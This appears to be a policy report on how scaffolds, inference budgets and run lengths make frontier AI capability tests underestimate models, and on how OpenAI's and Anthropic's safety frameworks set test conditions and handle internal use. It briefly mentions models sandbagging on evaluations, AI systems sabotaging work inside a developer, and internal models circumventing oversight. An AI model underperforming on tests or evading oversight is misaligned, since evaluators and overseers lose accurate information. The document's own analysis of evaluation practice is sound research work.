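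For a while, Google's staff had a strong scaffold, AlphaEvolve, that most customers couldn't buy. Google was already running AlphaEvolve's code across its data centres when it published the paper in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) presented the service to customers that December. The service was in private preview before it became generally available in July 2026.

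*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve that appeared five months after the AlphaEvolve paper. With a fairly small open model, it slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results at packing 26 and 32 circles into a square, but did worse at packing 11 hexagons. This isn't a clean comparison of the scaffolds, because the models were different and the CodeEvolve team knew what scores it had to beat. The results do suggest that a published design won't give its developer an advantage for long on problems that don't require private data, such as Google's workload records.

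CodeEvolve's own ablations, which held the model fixed, suggest that a good scaffold can partly substitute for compute. In packing 26 circles, a naive version of the scaffold needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result for 32 circles.

### The human work behind a strong scaffold

AlphaEvolve's results also depended on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that the experts spent many months working out how to specify their problems. They had to identify constraints they had never written down and find scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The co-mathematician's results also relied on human expertise. For example, after a reviewer agent found a gap in a proof, Lackenby realised that he knew how to fill it. The benchmark run allowed no such help,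 so it probably understates what the co-mathematician can do with an expert.

Evaluators usually have much less time. In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and found that it did not exceed the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities. In a later evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model and warned that other scaffolds might work much better.

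A developer's staff may spend months adapting a scaffold to a problem they care about. Evaluators who have only a day will get a lower result with the same model. Giving them the internal scaffold would remove only part of this difference, because they would also need people who know how to use it.

### Three sources of gains

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements like these "non-model gains", because they don't come from a better base model. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and GovAI, divide today's gains into three kinds:

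- Inference gain comes from spending more computing while the model works.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts or further training for a narrow use.
- Asset gain comes from restricted things that the original developers or testers didn't have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

This division helps explain what each experiment measured. Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was almost purely a systems gain, since the better runs cost less. The co-mathematician showed both a systems gain and an inference gain. AlphaEvolve's work on the data centres also depended on Google's records and hardware. These are similar to restricted assets but don't quite fit the definition, because the developer already owns them. For internal use, the definition should include anything available to the developer's staff but not to its evaluators.

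Asset gain is probably the hardest to estimate. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They also stress that asset gain applies only to the few organisations that hold the assets, while anyone can copy a scaffold's design once it is published.

One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many impressive systems did use the strongest models available. Big Sleep, for example, combined a Google model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. One reply is that even if the best model sets the limit, cheap improvements still let more people reach a dangerous level. That reply works for outside misuse but is less relevant to a developer's staff, who already have the best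 model. It matters more to them how far the test results fell below that limit.

### Does better training make scaffolds unnecessary?

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools. This training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, so a model may learn to plan, take notes and check its own work without a scaffold that makes it do so. If this trend continues, the elicitation gap should shrink, and a simple test harness might eventually be good enough.

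Astra's results offer some support for this view. In the same Standard harness, it scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for Sol. It invented a shorthand for its notes to track objects, rules and planned moves, which did some of what a better scaffold would have done. ARC Prize also ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote its own programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened, so nobody had to build those tools in advance.

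Goemans and colleagues agree that basic tools add less as models improve, but they argue that complex systems can add more, because better models make better use of them. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved as its underlying model did, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, did no better with larger models. However, these systems belong to one family, and the paper doesn't measure the trend across many.

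The ARC-AGI-3 comparison also shows how training can make a model more dependent on its scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and with summaries when a conversation gets too long. If a harness removes both, the model has to work in a way it wasn't trained to work. Astra handled this much better than Sol but still lost about 36 points.

Training may well remove the need for generic advice such as "make a plan" or "check your answer", but testers still need to match the conditions the model was trained for. A developer can easily close this part of the gap because it knows its own settings. Closing the gap between a good general harness and a specialised system like AlphaEvolve takes much more work, and there is little evidence that this gap is shrinking.

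### Which tasks gain most

Scaffolds help most when a task is long, the model has to build on what it learned earlier, and software can check the result. Searches for better algorithms and puzzle games with many moves have all three features. Tools can also help a lot with problems that need exact calculation or specialised literature.

Gains are small when the starting point is already good, as with the molecular prediction algorithm. They are also small near the maximum score, as with Astra in the Provider Adapter, where even the choice of reasoning effort changed the result by only about 3 points. A small percentage gain can still be valuable, because one per cent of Gemini's training time is a lot of computing.

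Scaffolds are less reliable when checking the work depends on judgement. Reviewer agents can accept a flawed proof, and Zheng and colleagues think current models are far behind people at deciding what to do when a plan hits unexpected trouble. AlphaEvolve needs automatic feedback, so Novikov and colleagues limit its scope to tasks that don't need manual experiments.

By this reasoning, scaffolding should help a great deal with cyberattacks, since an agent can test an exploit thousands of times. It should help with some parts of AI research more than others, because an agent can quickly measure whether training code runs faster but can't quickly test whether a research direction is worth a year's work. None of these comparisons covers biological weapons. A scaffold could search the literature and check calculations for a novice, but it can't repeat a failed laboratory procedure thousands of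 times overnight. A developer with limited time for elicitation should therefore put most of its scaffold work into cyber tests and the engineering side of AI research, where tests with a weak harness are most likely to miss a model that has reached the threshold.

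## How much do larger inference budgets and longer runs add?

After choosing a scaffold, a tester still has to set the model's inference budget and time limit. Using ten times as many tokens adds about ten percentage points to a model's score on some benchmarks but almost nothing on others, depending partly on whether the model can detect its mistakes.

### Three ways to spend more

A model can reason for longer before it answers. Developers sell this as a setting, such as the five effort levels on Anthropic's models.

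It can also make many attempts, each with no memory of the others. The attempts can run at the same time, so fifty of them cost fifty times as much as one but needn't take longer.

A model can also keep working on a single attempt. For example, it can write a program, see it crash, fix the bug and try again. This takes time as well as money, so a short time limit can still cut the model off even when the token budget is generous.

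### The mathematics of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

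The formula applies to one task with a known *p*. It is tempting to put a benchmark score in its place, but a score of 5% is an average over many tasks, and very different models can have the same average:

| Model's chances on 100 tasks | Score with one attempt each | Score with 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 92% |
| 50% on ten tasks, zero on the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% on five tasks, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

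In the last row, extra attempts add nothing. Putting the average into the formula always gives the most optimistic answer, because any variation between tasks lowers the true figure.

A tester has to repeat each task many times to find out which row a model is in. If a model fails a task three times in a row, its true chance of success could still be as high as 63% (at the 95% confidence level). It takes 59 straight failures to lower that upper limit to 5%.

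### Recognising a correct answer

Having fifty answers, one of them right, helps someone only if they can tell which one it is. If they pick at random, they are no more likely to be right than if they had generated a single answer.

Code often meets this condition, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Many machine-learning experiments meet it too, because a researcher can train a small model with a proposed change and measure whether it learns faster. An agent can do this hundreds of times overnight and keep the best result.

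These checks aren't perfect. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the more candidates an agent tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck or because of a flaw in the tests. But they are much better than anything available to a novice choosing between fifty versions of a laboratory protocol.

### What the largest public study found

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The researchers are mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

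The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple scaffold. The five benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), twelve public FrontierMath problems, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria). The team also reused AISI's data from 71 short hacking challenges and from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

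Three things differed from an ordinary test:

- Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. The limits were 50 million for the hacking challenges and 100 million for The Last Ones.
- Compaction, as in the better ARC-AGI-3 harness, let a run continue after it outgrew the model's context window.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the experiment it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. In the other it learned only that the answer had been saved.

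Each model attempted each task five times in each version. A second model judged the answers and stopped a run if the last few were all essentially the same.

The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the largest one in the study. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
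|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks gain little from budgets larger than the usual ones. For TerminalBench, that is a little misleading. The gain is small because 10 million tokens is only about a third more than the usual 7.3 million, and relative to the increase in budget, it is nearly as large as the gain on FrontierMath. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. The effect is much larger when testers start from a smaller budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute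 finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between one million and ten million tokens.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain for different reasons. The test had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 percentage points is about one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models, with a spread nearly as large as the average.

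### Where the curves flatten

The researchers called a curve flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, the HealthBench curves for all six models were flat before they reached the usual 16,000 tokens. TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six at 10 million tokens, and scores on the hacking challenges were still rising for all ten models at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving.

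Most unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended with budget left because the model kept submitting the same answer, so more tokens wouldn't have helped. On these benchmarks, three or four submissions were enough to get about 90% of the gain from resubmitting. A different scaffold might have got the model unstuck, so the team calls its results a conservative lower bound.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25 points there when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. A real user with a hard question in classics or chemistry has no grader, so the 9-point gain is closer to what they could get. Even that is an overestimate, because the study counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When the team counted only the first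 or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it.

The researchers also compared one long run with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens. At the largest budgets, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% with one run to 61% with ten, though again only for someone who can pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath it rose from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Long tasks first need enough tokens in each run, because ten attempts that each run out halfway are worth less than one that finishes.

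Newer models generally gained less from having the token budget split in this way and more from a longer run. They also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. They solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, but they weren't consistently cheaper. A budget large enough to test last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, and if a developer never changes its test budget, its elicitation gap could grow unnoticed.

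### Cyber tests at different budgets

These results matter most for threshold determinations about cyberattacks, because the task is long and the attacker can see what works. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model it tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already a large budget by the standards of most benchmarks, would have concluded that no model could do it.

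AISI also explains why a fixed token budget leads to underestimates of capability. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. The longest tasks also most resemble a real attack.

AISI compared runs of up to 10 million and up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The models kept making progress as the token budget grew, and AISI expected them to get further with more inference. McFadyen and colleagues report slightly more mixed results. Three of the five models they included were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps on average.

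The short hacking challenges depend less on budget. The Decoder reports that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and that some needed 50 million. The other 92% were either solved with less or not solved at all. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, nonetheless concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

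AISI itself uses a much smaller token budget when it estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which take people up to 12 hours. AISI says that without the cap, success rates would be so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate" (quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*).

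This cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, which requires constant conditions, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. The testers chose it partly to keep scores down, so a score under it is far below the most the model can do, and the newest models' scores are already close to the ceiling.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Answers can be checked more objectively in mathematics than in almost any other field. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked ones he thought were both difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checks the result, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing.

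Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Its solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. An eight-hour limit, like the one in the invented example at the start, would have reduced Astra's score to zero.

Epoch also made a number of less systematic attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra. Across all attempts the model solved five problems:

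| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, for two and a half times as many solutions.

The extra attempts had higher spending limits, but the agent's set-up also varied and some problems got more tries than others, so the results don't show how much the larger budget added by itself. Epoch AI doesn't count the results towards Astra's score for this reason, and suggests that future work could test budgets and attempts separately.

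Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none of those runs would have succeeded under the benchmark's limit. This suggests that the higher spending limit mattered. But Astra also failed at least once on each of the three problems, so the extra tries probably mattered too. The agent's set-up may have mattered least. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that on another set of open conjectures, an agent with subagents and a library of papers was no more accurate than a basic agent.

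The table also illustrates the problem with averages. Astra's average chance of success per attempt, with every problem counted equally, was a little under 5%. At that rate, the formula predicts that Astra would solve about nine of the 68 problems with three attempts at each, and more than 60 with fifty. Astra made two to five attempts at most problems and solved five of the 68. It solved two of those on every attempt and three on some attempts, and it failed all 172 attempts at the other 63. It may solve some of those 63 with fifty attempts at each, but the average gives no reason to expect it.

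Part of what looks like a limit on mathematical ability may also come from requiring proofs in Lean, where they can be checked reliably. An earlier OpenAI proof of an Erdős result ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model with a correct idea could easily spend $300 before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

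By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Failure at $300 was therefore weak evidence that a problem was out of reach. But Epoch's list doesn't record what the outside solutions cost or how many attempts they took, and the proofs may have come from a stronger model, so the solutions could reflect a time gap, a larger budget or both.

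### What inference scaling does to governance

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) asks how regulation would be affected if much of a model's capability comes from the computing power it uses when it runs.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to pick out the models that need the most scrutiny. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. This works if models trained with more compute are more capable. Ord worries that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it were given 10,000 times as much inference.

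Ord's example is plausible, but it needs favourable assumptions. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference is equivalent to between 3 and 10 times more training. At that rate, 10,000 times more inference would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more training, and his example needs 1,000. The same research found that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so extra inference might stop helping before a developer reaches 10,000 times more. Ord acknowledges these plateaus, and he doesn't want to abandon training thresholds, because he thinks the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training.

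Heavy inference requirements also limit how widely a capability can be used. If a task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This would slow the effect on the economy, but it gives less protection against misuse, since someone who wants to break into one hospital can use all their compute on that target. Ord mentions chemical and biological weapons here, but he also argues that inference helps most on tasks with objectively checkable answers, which makes the argument stronger for cyberattacks than for laboratory work.

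He then considers inference that a developer spends during training. The developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Without search, its final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. With a search that ran the network thousands of times, it reached 5,185, far above any human. Each round of training moved some of the benefit of search into the network.

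If the same method works for language models, a result that takes an enormous budget today could be cheap to get from the next model, and outsiders might not know until its release. Ord cautions that the method may not work, or may work only in fields like mathematics and coding. A developer near a threshold still has reason to test its current model at a very high budget, even one that no attacker could afford, because the result might be an early sign of what the next model will do at an ordinary price.

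He suggests that regulators rely more on capability tests that assume large inference budgets. Testers then have to use the threat model to decide how large the budget should be. If a biological threat model involves a team with millions of dollars, the budget per task can be very large. The first version of Anthropic's AI research threshold depended on whether models could replace the company's researchers at competitive cost, so a run that cost far more than the researcher it replaced wouldn't count towards it.

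### Can training put a bound on the gap?

Developers arguably needn't worry much about capability their tests have missed, because reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, especially coding, is itself a powerful form of elicitation. A model should score close to its best on the kinds of task it was trained on, at the inference budget used in training.

Messier tasks, such as running a business or planning a research programme, are harder to mark, and a model may do worse on them than it could. To be safe, the developer assumes that better elicitation would raise the model's performance to its level on the tasks it was trained on. Say a model completes 80% of coding tasks that take a person a day, but only 30% of equally long tasks in a messy field. The developer treats 80% as the upper bound in both, so it can assume that better elicitation would add at most 50 points in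 the messy field without having to find the best scaffold.

This is useful because it replaces an open-ended search with a measurement, and it errs on the side of caution. It has three weaknesses.

The bound holds only at the budget used in training. Supporters of the argument accept that much more inference could help. One rough guess is that it lets current models do what later models will do in six to twelve months, but at a much higher cost that makes it somewhat impractical. That cost may rule it out for ordinary business use, but a state or a well-funded group might pay it, and six to twelve months is a long time for a threshold determination. The models in the AISI study were also still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, even though its tasks resemble the coding tasks that developers train on.

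It also isn't clear how to match a messy task with one the model was trained on. Two tasks that each take a person a day may be hard for different reasons, and a model could be better at the messy one, perhaps because its training data includes a lot about the subject.

As models improve, the bound also stops ruling anything out. Once a model completes nearly all the day-long coding tasks, the cautious assumption is that it could complete nearly all day-long tasks of any kind, including dangerous ones. A developer would then have to either accept that assumption and treat the threshold as met, or go back to estimating the gap directly.

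### What undisclosed budgets leave open

Outsiders cannot use any of these curves to work out what a model achieves inside the company that made it. Reading a score off a curve requires knowing the budget per task, and no developer has published the per-task budget it uses internally.

McFadyen and colleagues report that the largest runs of The Last Ones had a cost cap of about $80. The $7,000 a day at the 90th percentile of OpenAI's research organisation would pay for nearly 90 such runs. Its staff could therefore easily exceed the budgets in AISI's tests, but a daily total doesn't show whether they do.

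Knowing the budget wouldn't settle the question either. The curves in the AISI study stop at 50 or 100 million tokens for the cyber tasks and at 5 to 30 million for the other benchmarks. Some had flattened by then and others were still climbing, so extending them further would be a guess. In addition, the spending at OpenAI went on research and engineering, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would do with that budget on a hacking or biology task, which few employees have reason to run.

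Working backwards from a success is no easier. When a developer announces that its model has proved a theorem or found a software flaw, outsiders seldom learn how many problems it tried, how often it failed or what the work cost. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results "a numerator without a denominator". The announcement looks the same whether the model succeeded once in three attempts or once in ten thousand, although the difference matters a great deal for judging the model.

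McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources on the seven benchmarks, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and more than half didn't give the number of times the model had tried each task. For many models, then, outsiders know neither the budget the developer's staff use nor the budget that produced the published score, so they can't work out the difference.

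## What do safety frameworks and laws say about test conditions?

OpenAI, Anthropic, the EU, California and New York all let the developer decide how many tokens a model gets during a test and how long it may run. On other test conditions, their rules range from fairly specific to non-existent. Most of the specific rules concern outside attackers, so they require the developer to match an attacker's set-up rather than its own. The main exception is AI research, where OpenAI and Anthropic define thresholds by what models do for their own researchers.

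Developers commonly promise to test thoroughly, and METR lists full capability elicitation among the common elements of frontier safety policies. But some people can get a model to do more than others can, so the promise is vague until the developer specifies whose use the tests are meant to reflect.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets three conditions for tests of dangerous capabilities:

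- The model runs at the highest-capability tier of system settings.
- It almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI may need a separate version of the model for this, such as a helpful-only one.
- It has the best scaffolds available at the time.

OpenAI says tests should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model it plans to deploy, given the kind of access that adversary would have. If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, for example, testers should fine-tune the model before testing it, because anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same.

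OpenAI's rule on scaffolds is ambiguous because it doesn't say who they must be available to. Read literally, it requires testers to use an internal scaffold if that is the best one. But the stated purpose is to match what attackers could do, and attackers don't have OpenAI's internal tools. Given that purpose, a good public scaffold would be enough.

The framework also sets no minimum number of tokens, hours, attempts or agents. In cyber tests such as AISI's simulated network attack, two testers with different token budgets could therefore both follow OpenAI's three rules and reach opposite conclusions.

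OpenAI says that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, which could make up for some of this. The company says it takes the uncertainty into account, watches for better elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't say how much it allows for the uncertainty or when it will next test. It is more specific about sandbagging, saying that testers should either find a way to overcome it or allow for it with a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

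### OpenAI's thresholds for AI research

The High threshold for AI self-improvement, the third category of risk in the framework, depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, so what an outside adversary could do with the model is a poor guide to whether it has been reached. A model reaches the threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' situation in 2024.

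A model reaches the Critical level if it either works as a research scientist at a superhuman level or produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace has to last for several months, so OpenAI calls this second criterion a lagging indicator.

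All of these definitions except the superhuman scientist refer to OpenAI's own staff or rate of progress. A test in a generic scaffold could provide evidence about whether a model meets them, but it couldn't show how much the model helps a researcher who has connected it to the company's code and computing cluster. OpenAI doesn't mention the difference between these two setups in its general rules on test conditions.

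### Does OpenAI's framework cover internal use?

The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including "significant agents deployed only internally". If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will assess a version from partway through development.

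A model that OpenAI has already assessed can come back into scope if a significant change in its deployment conditions means the existing report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning access, the release of weights and significant new features. All three would affect customers, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a better scaffold for its own staff would count. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

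Crossing a threshold also has different consequences for internal use in each category. At the High level, all three categories require stronger security, but only cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. In biology, safeguards against misuse are required before external deployment. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development in any category until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans a release. Failing to detect that a model had crossed a Critical threshold would therefore matter inside the company immediately, while the same failure at the High threshold in biology would matter mainly at release.

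### The promised rewrite and the reviews at each stage

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dates from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

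In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, but by mid-November it did not appear to have published a new version.

On 18 November, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may review that assessment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

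Every model now has to pass a review before employees can use it for practical work, whereas the framework was previously organised mainly around release. The decision also covers part of the internal configuration. Once a model is deployed internally, staff can give it wider internet access and connect it to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement.

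However, a review of safeguards doesn't establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI could conclude that its monitoring is good enough for a model with access to internal code without measuring how much that access improves the model's performance. The research stage also takes place in sandboxes, and OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. If it relies on tests from this stage when it approves internal deployment, the model may have had fewer tools in the tests than staff will give it a week later. Starting with restricted access is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it makes it more important to test the model again with the tools staff will give it.

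### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The legal document is weaker on both test conditions and internal use. In it, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and repeats that a one-time elicitation is a lower bound, but leaves out the rules on settings, refusals and scaffolds. The document covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally, but the only risk it covers for internal models is that they circumvent oversight. This wording could exclude a model that was able to design a biological weapon but showed no sign of evading control, while only employees used it.

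OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This can be consistent with its statement about lower bounds if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't find a simple software flaw is unlikely to break into a hardened system. This inference depends on good elicitation, since a model might fail the easy task only because it lacked a debugger.

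The document is more useful on changes after release. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to believe the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because a change in how the model is used or integrated into OpenAI's own systems materially increases the risk. A powerful new internal scaffold could be such a change. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model at least as safe as a comparable one.

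### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, reasoning that specific methods can quickly become outdated.

Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, required Anthropic to show that its researchers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources for their results to indicate what a realistic attacker could do. Because an attacker might bypass the safeguards or steal the model, testers had to use versions without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little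 as possible.

Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

A footnote limited the improvements Anthropic had to allow for to "widely accessible" ones, meaning techniques available to a moderately resourced group. It excluded any that required large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This is reasonable for bioweapons, since a small group of terrorists won't have Anthropic's private tools. But it also excludes much of what might make a developer's internal configuration stronger than anyone else's.

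The same testing rules applied to Anthropic's AI research thresholds, where the exclusion makes little sense. The lower threshold concerned a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic explained in its log of changes that the main danger in that case was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. Such a system would have both the custom infrastructure and the confidential information.

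Anthropic reduced the problem by also setting an easier checkpoint. If a model couldn't complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic could treat both AI research thresholds as out of reach. A model that fails such tasks in a good general scaffold is unlikely to replace a researcher, even with better tools. Once models began to pass this checkpoint, Anthropic had to test for the thresholds themselves, using rules written with outside attackers in mind.

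Version 2.2 did have a clear rule for retesting, which required Anthropic to reassess a model after six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated, even if the model itself hadn't changed. Anthropic measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no way to estimate how much they added.

### What replaced it in version 3.4

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, no longer includes the elicitation standard. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises instead to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence and reasoning in regular Risk Reports.

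An evaluator could have used version 2.2 to say in advance that a test was inadequate, for example because the model still refused harmful requests. Under version 3.4, the evaluator has to wait for the Risk Report and argue that its evidence is too weak. Anthropic may still test to the old standard, or to a higher one, but this policy no longer requires it to.

However, internal conditions have become much more important to the thresholds. The policy lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

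The threshold for automated research depends directly on Anthropic's own work. The first of the threshold's two conditions is replacing the company's researchers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. If a researcher costs $2,000 per working day, models that could do the same work for $10,000 would presumably meet the cost condition, while models that cost $50,000 would not.

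This condition implies a rough inference budget, which the testing rules leave out. To find out whether the models meet it, Anthropic needs to know what they can do with a budget of up to five times the cost of the staff they would replace, and with the code, data and computing cluster those staff use. A benchmark run in a standard scaffold can provide evidence, but it measures something different from the threshold.

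A developer can't establish the alternative condition, a doubled rate of AI progress, with a capability test alone. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. Because Anthropic looks at the result of its actual research, the assessment automatically covers whatever scaffolds, budgets and tools its staff use.

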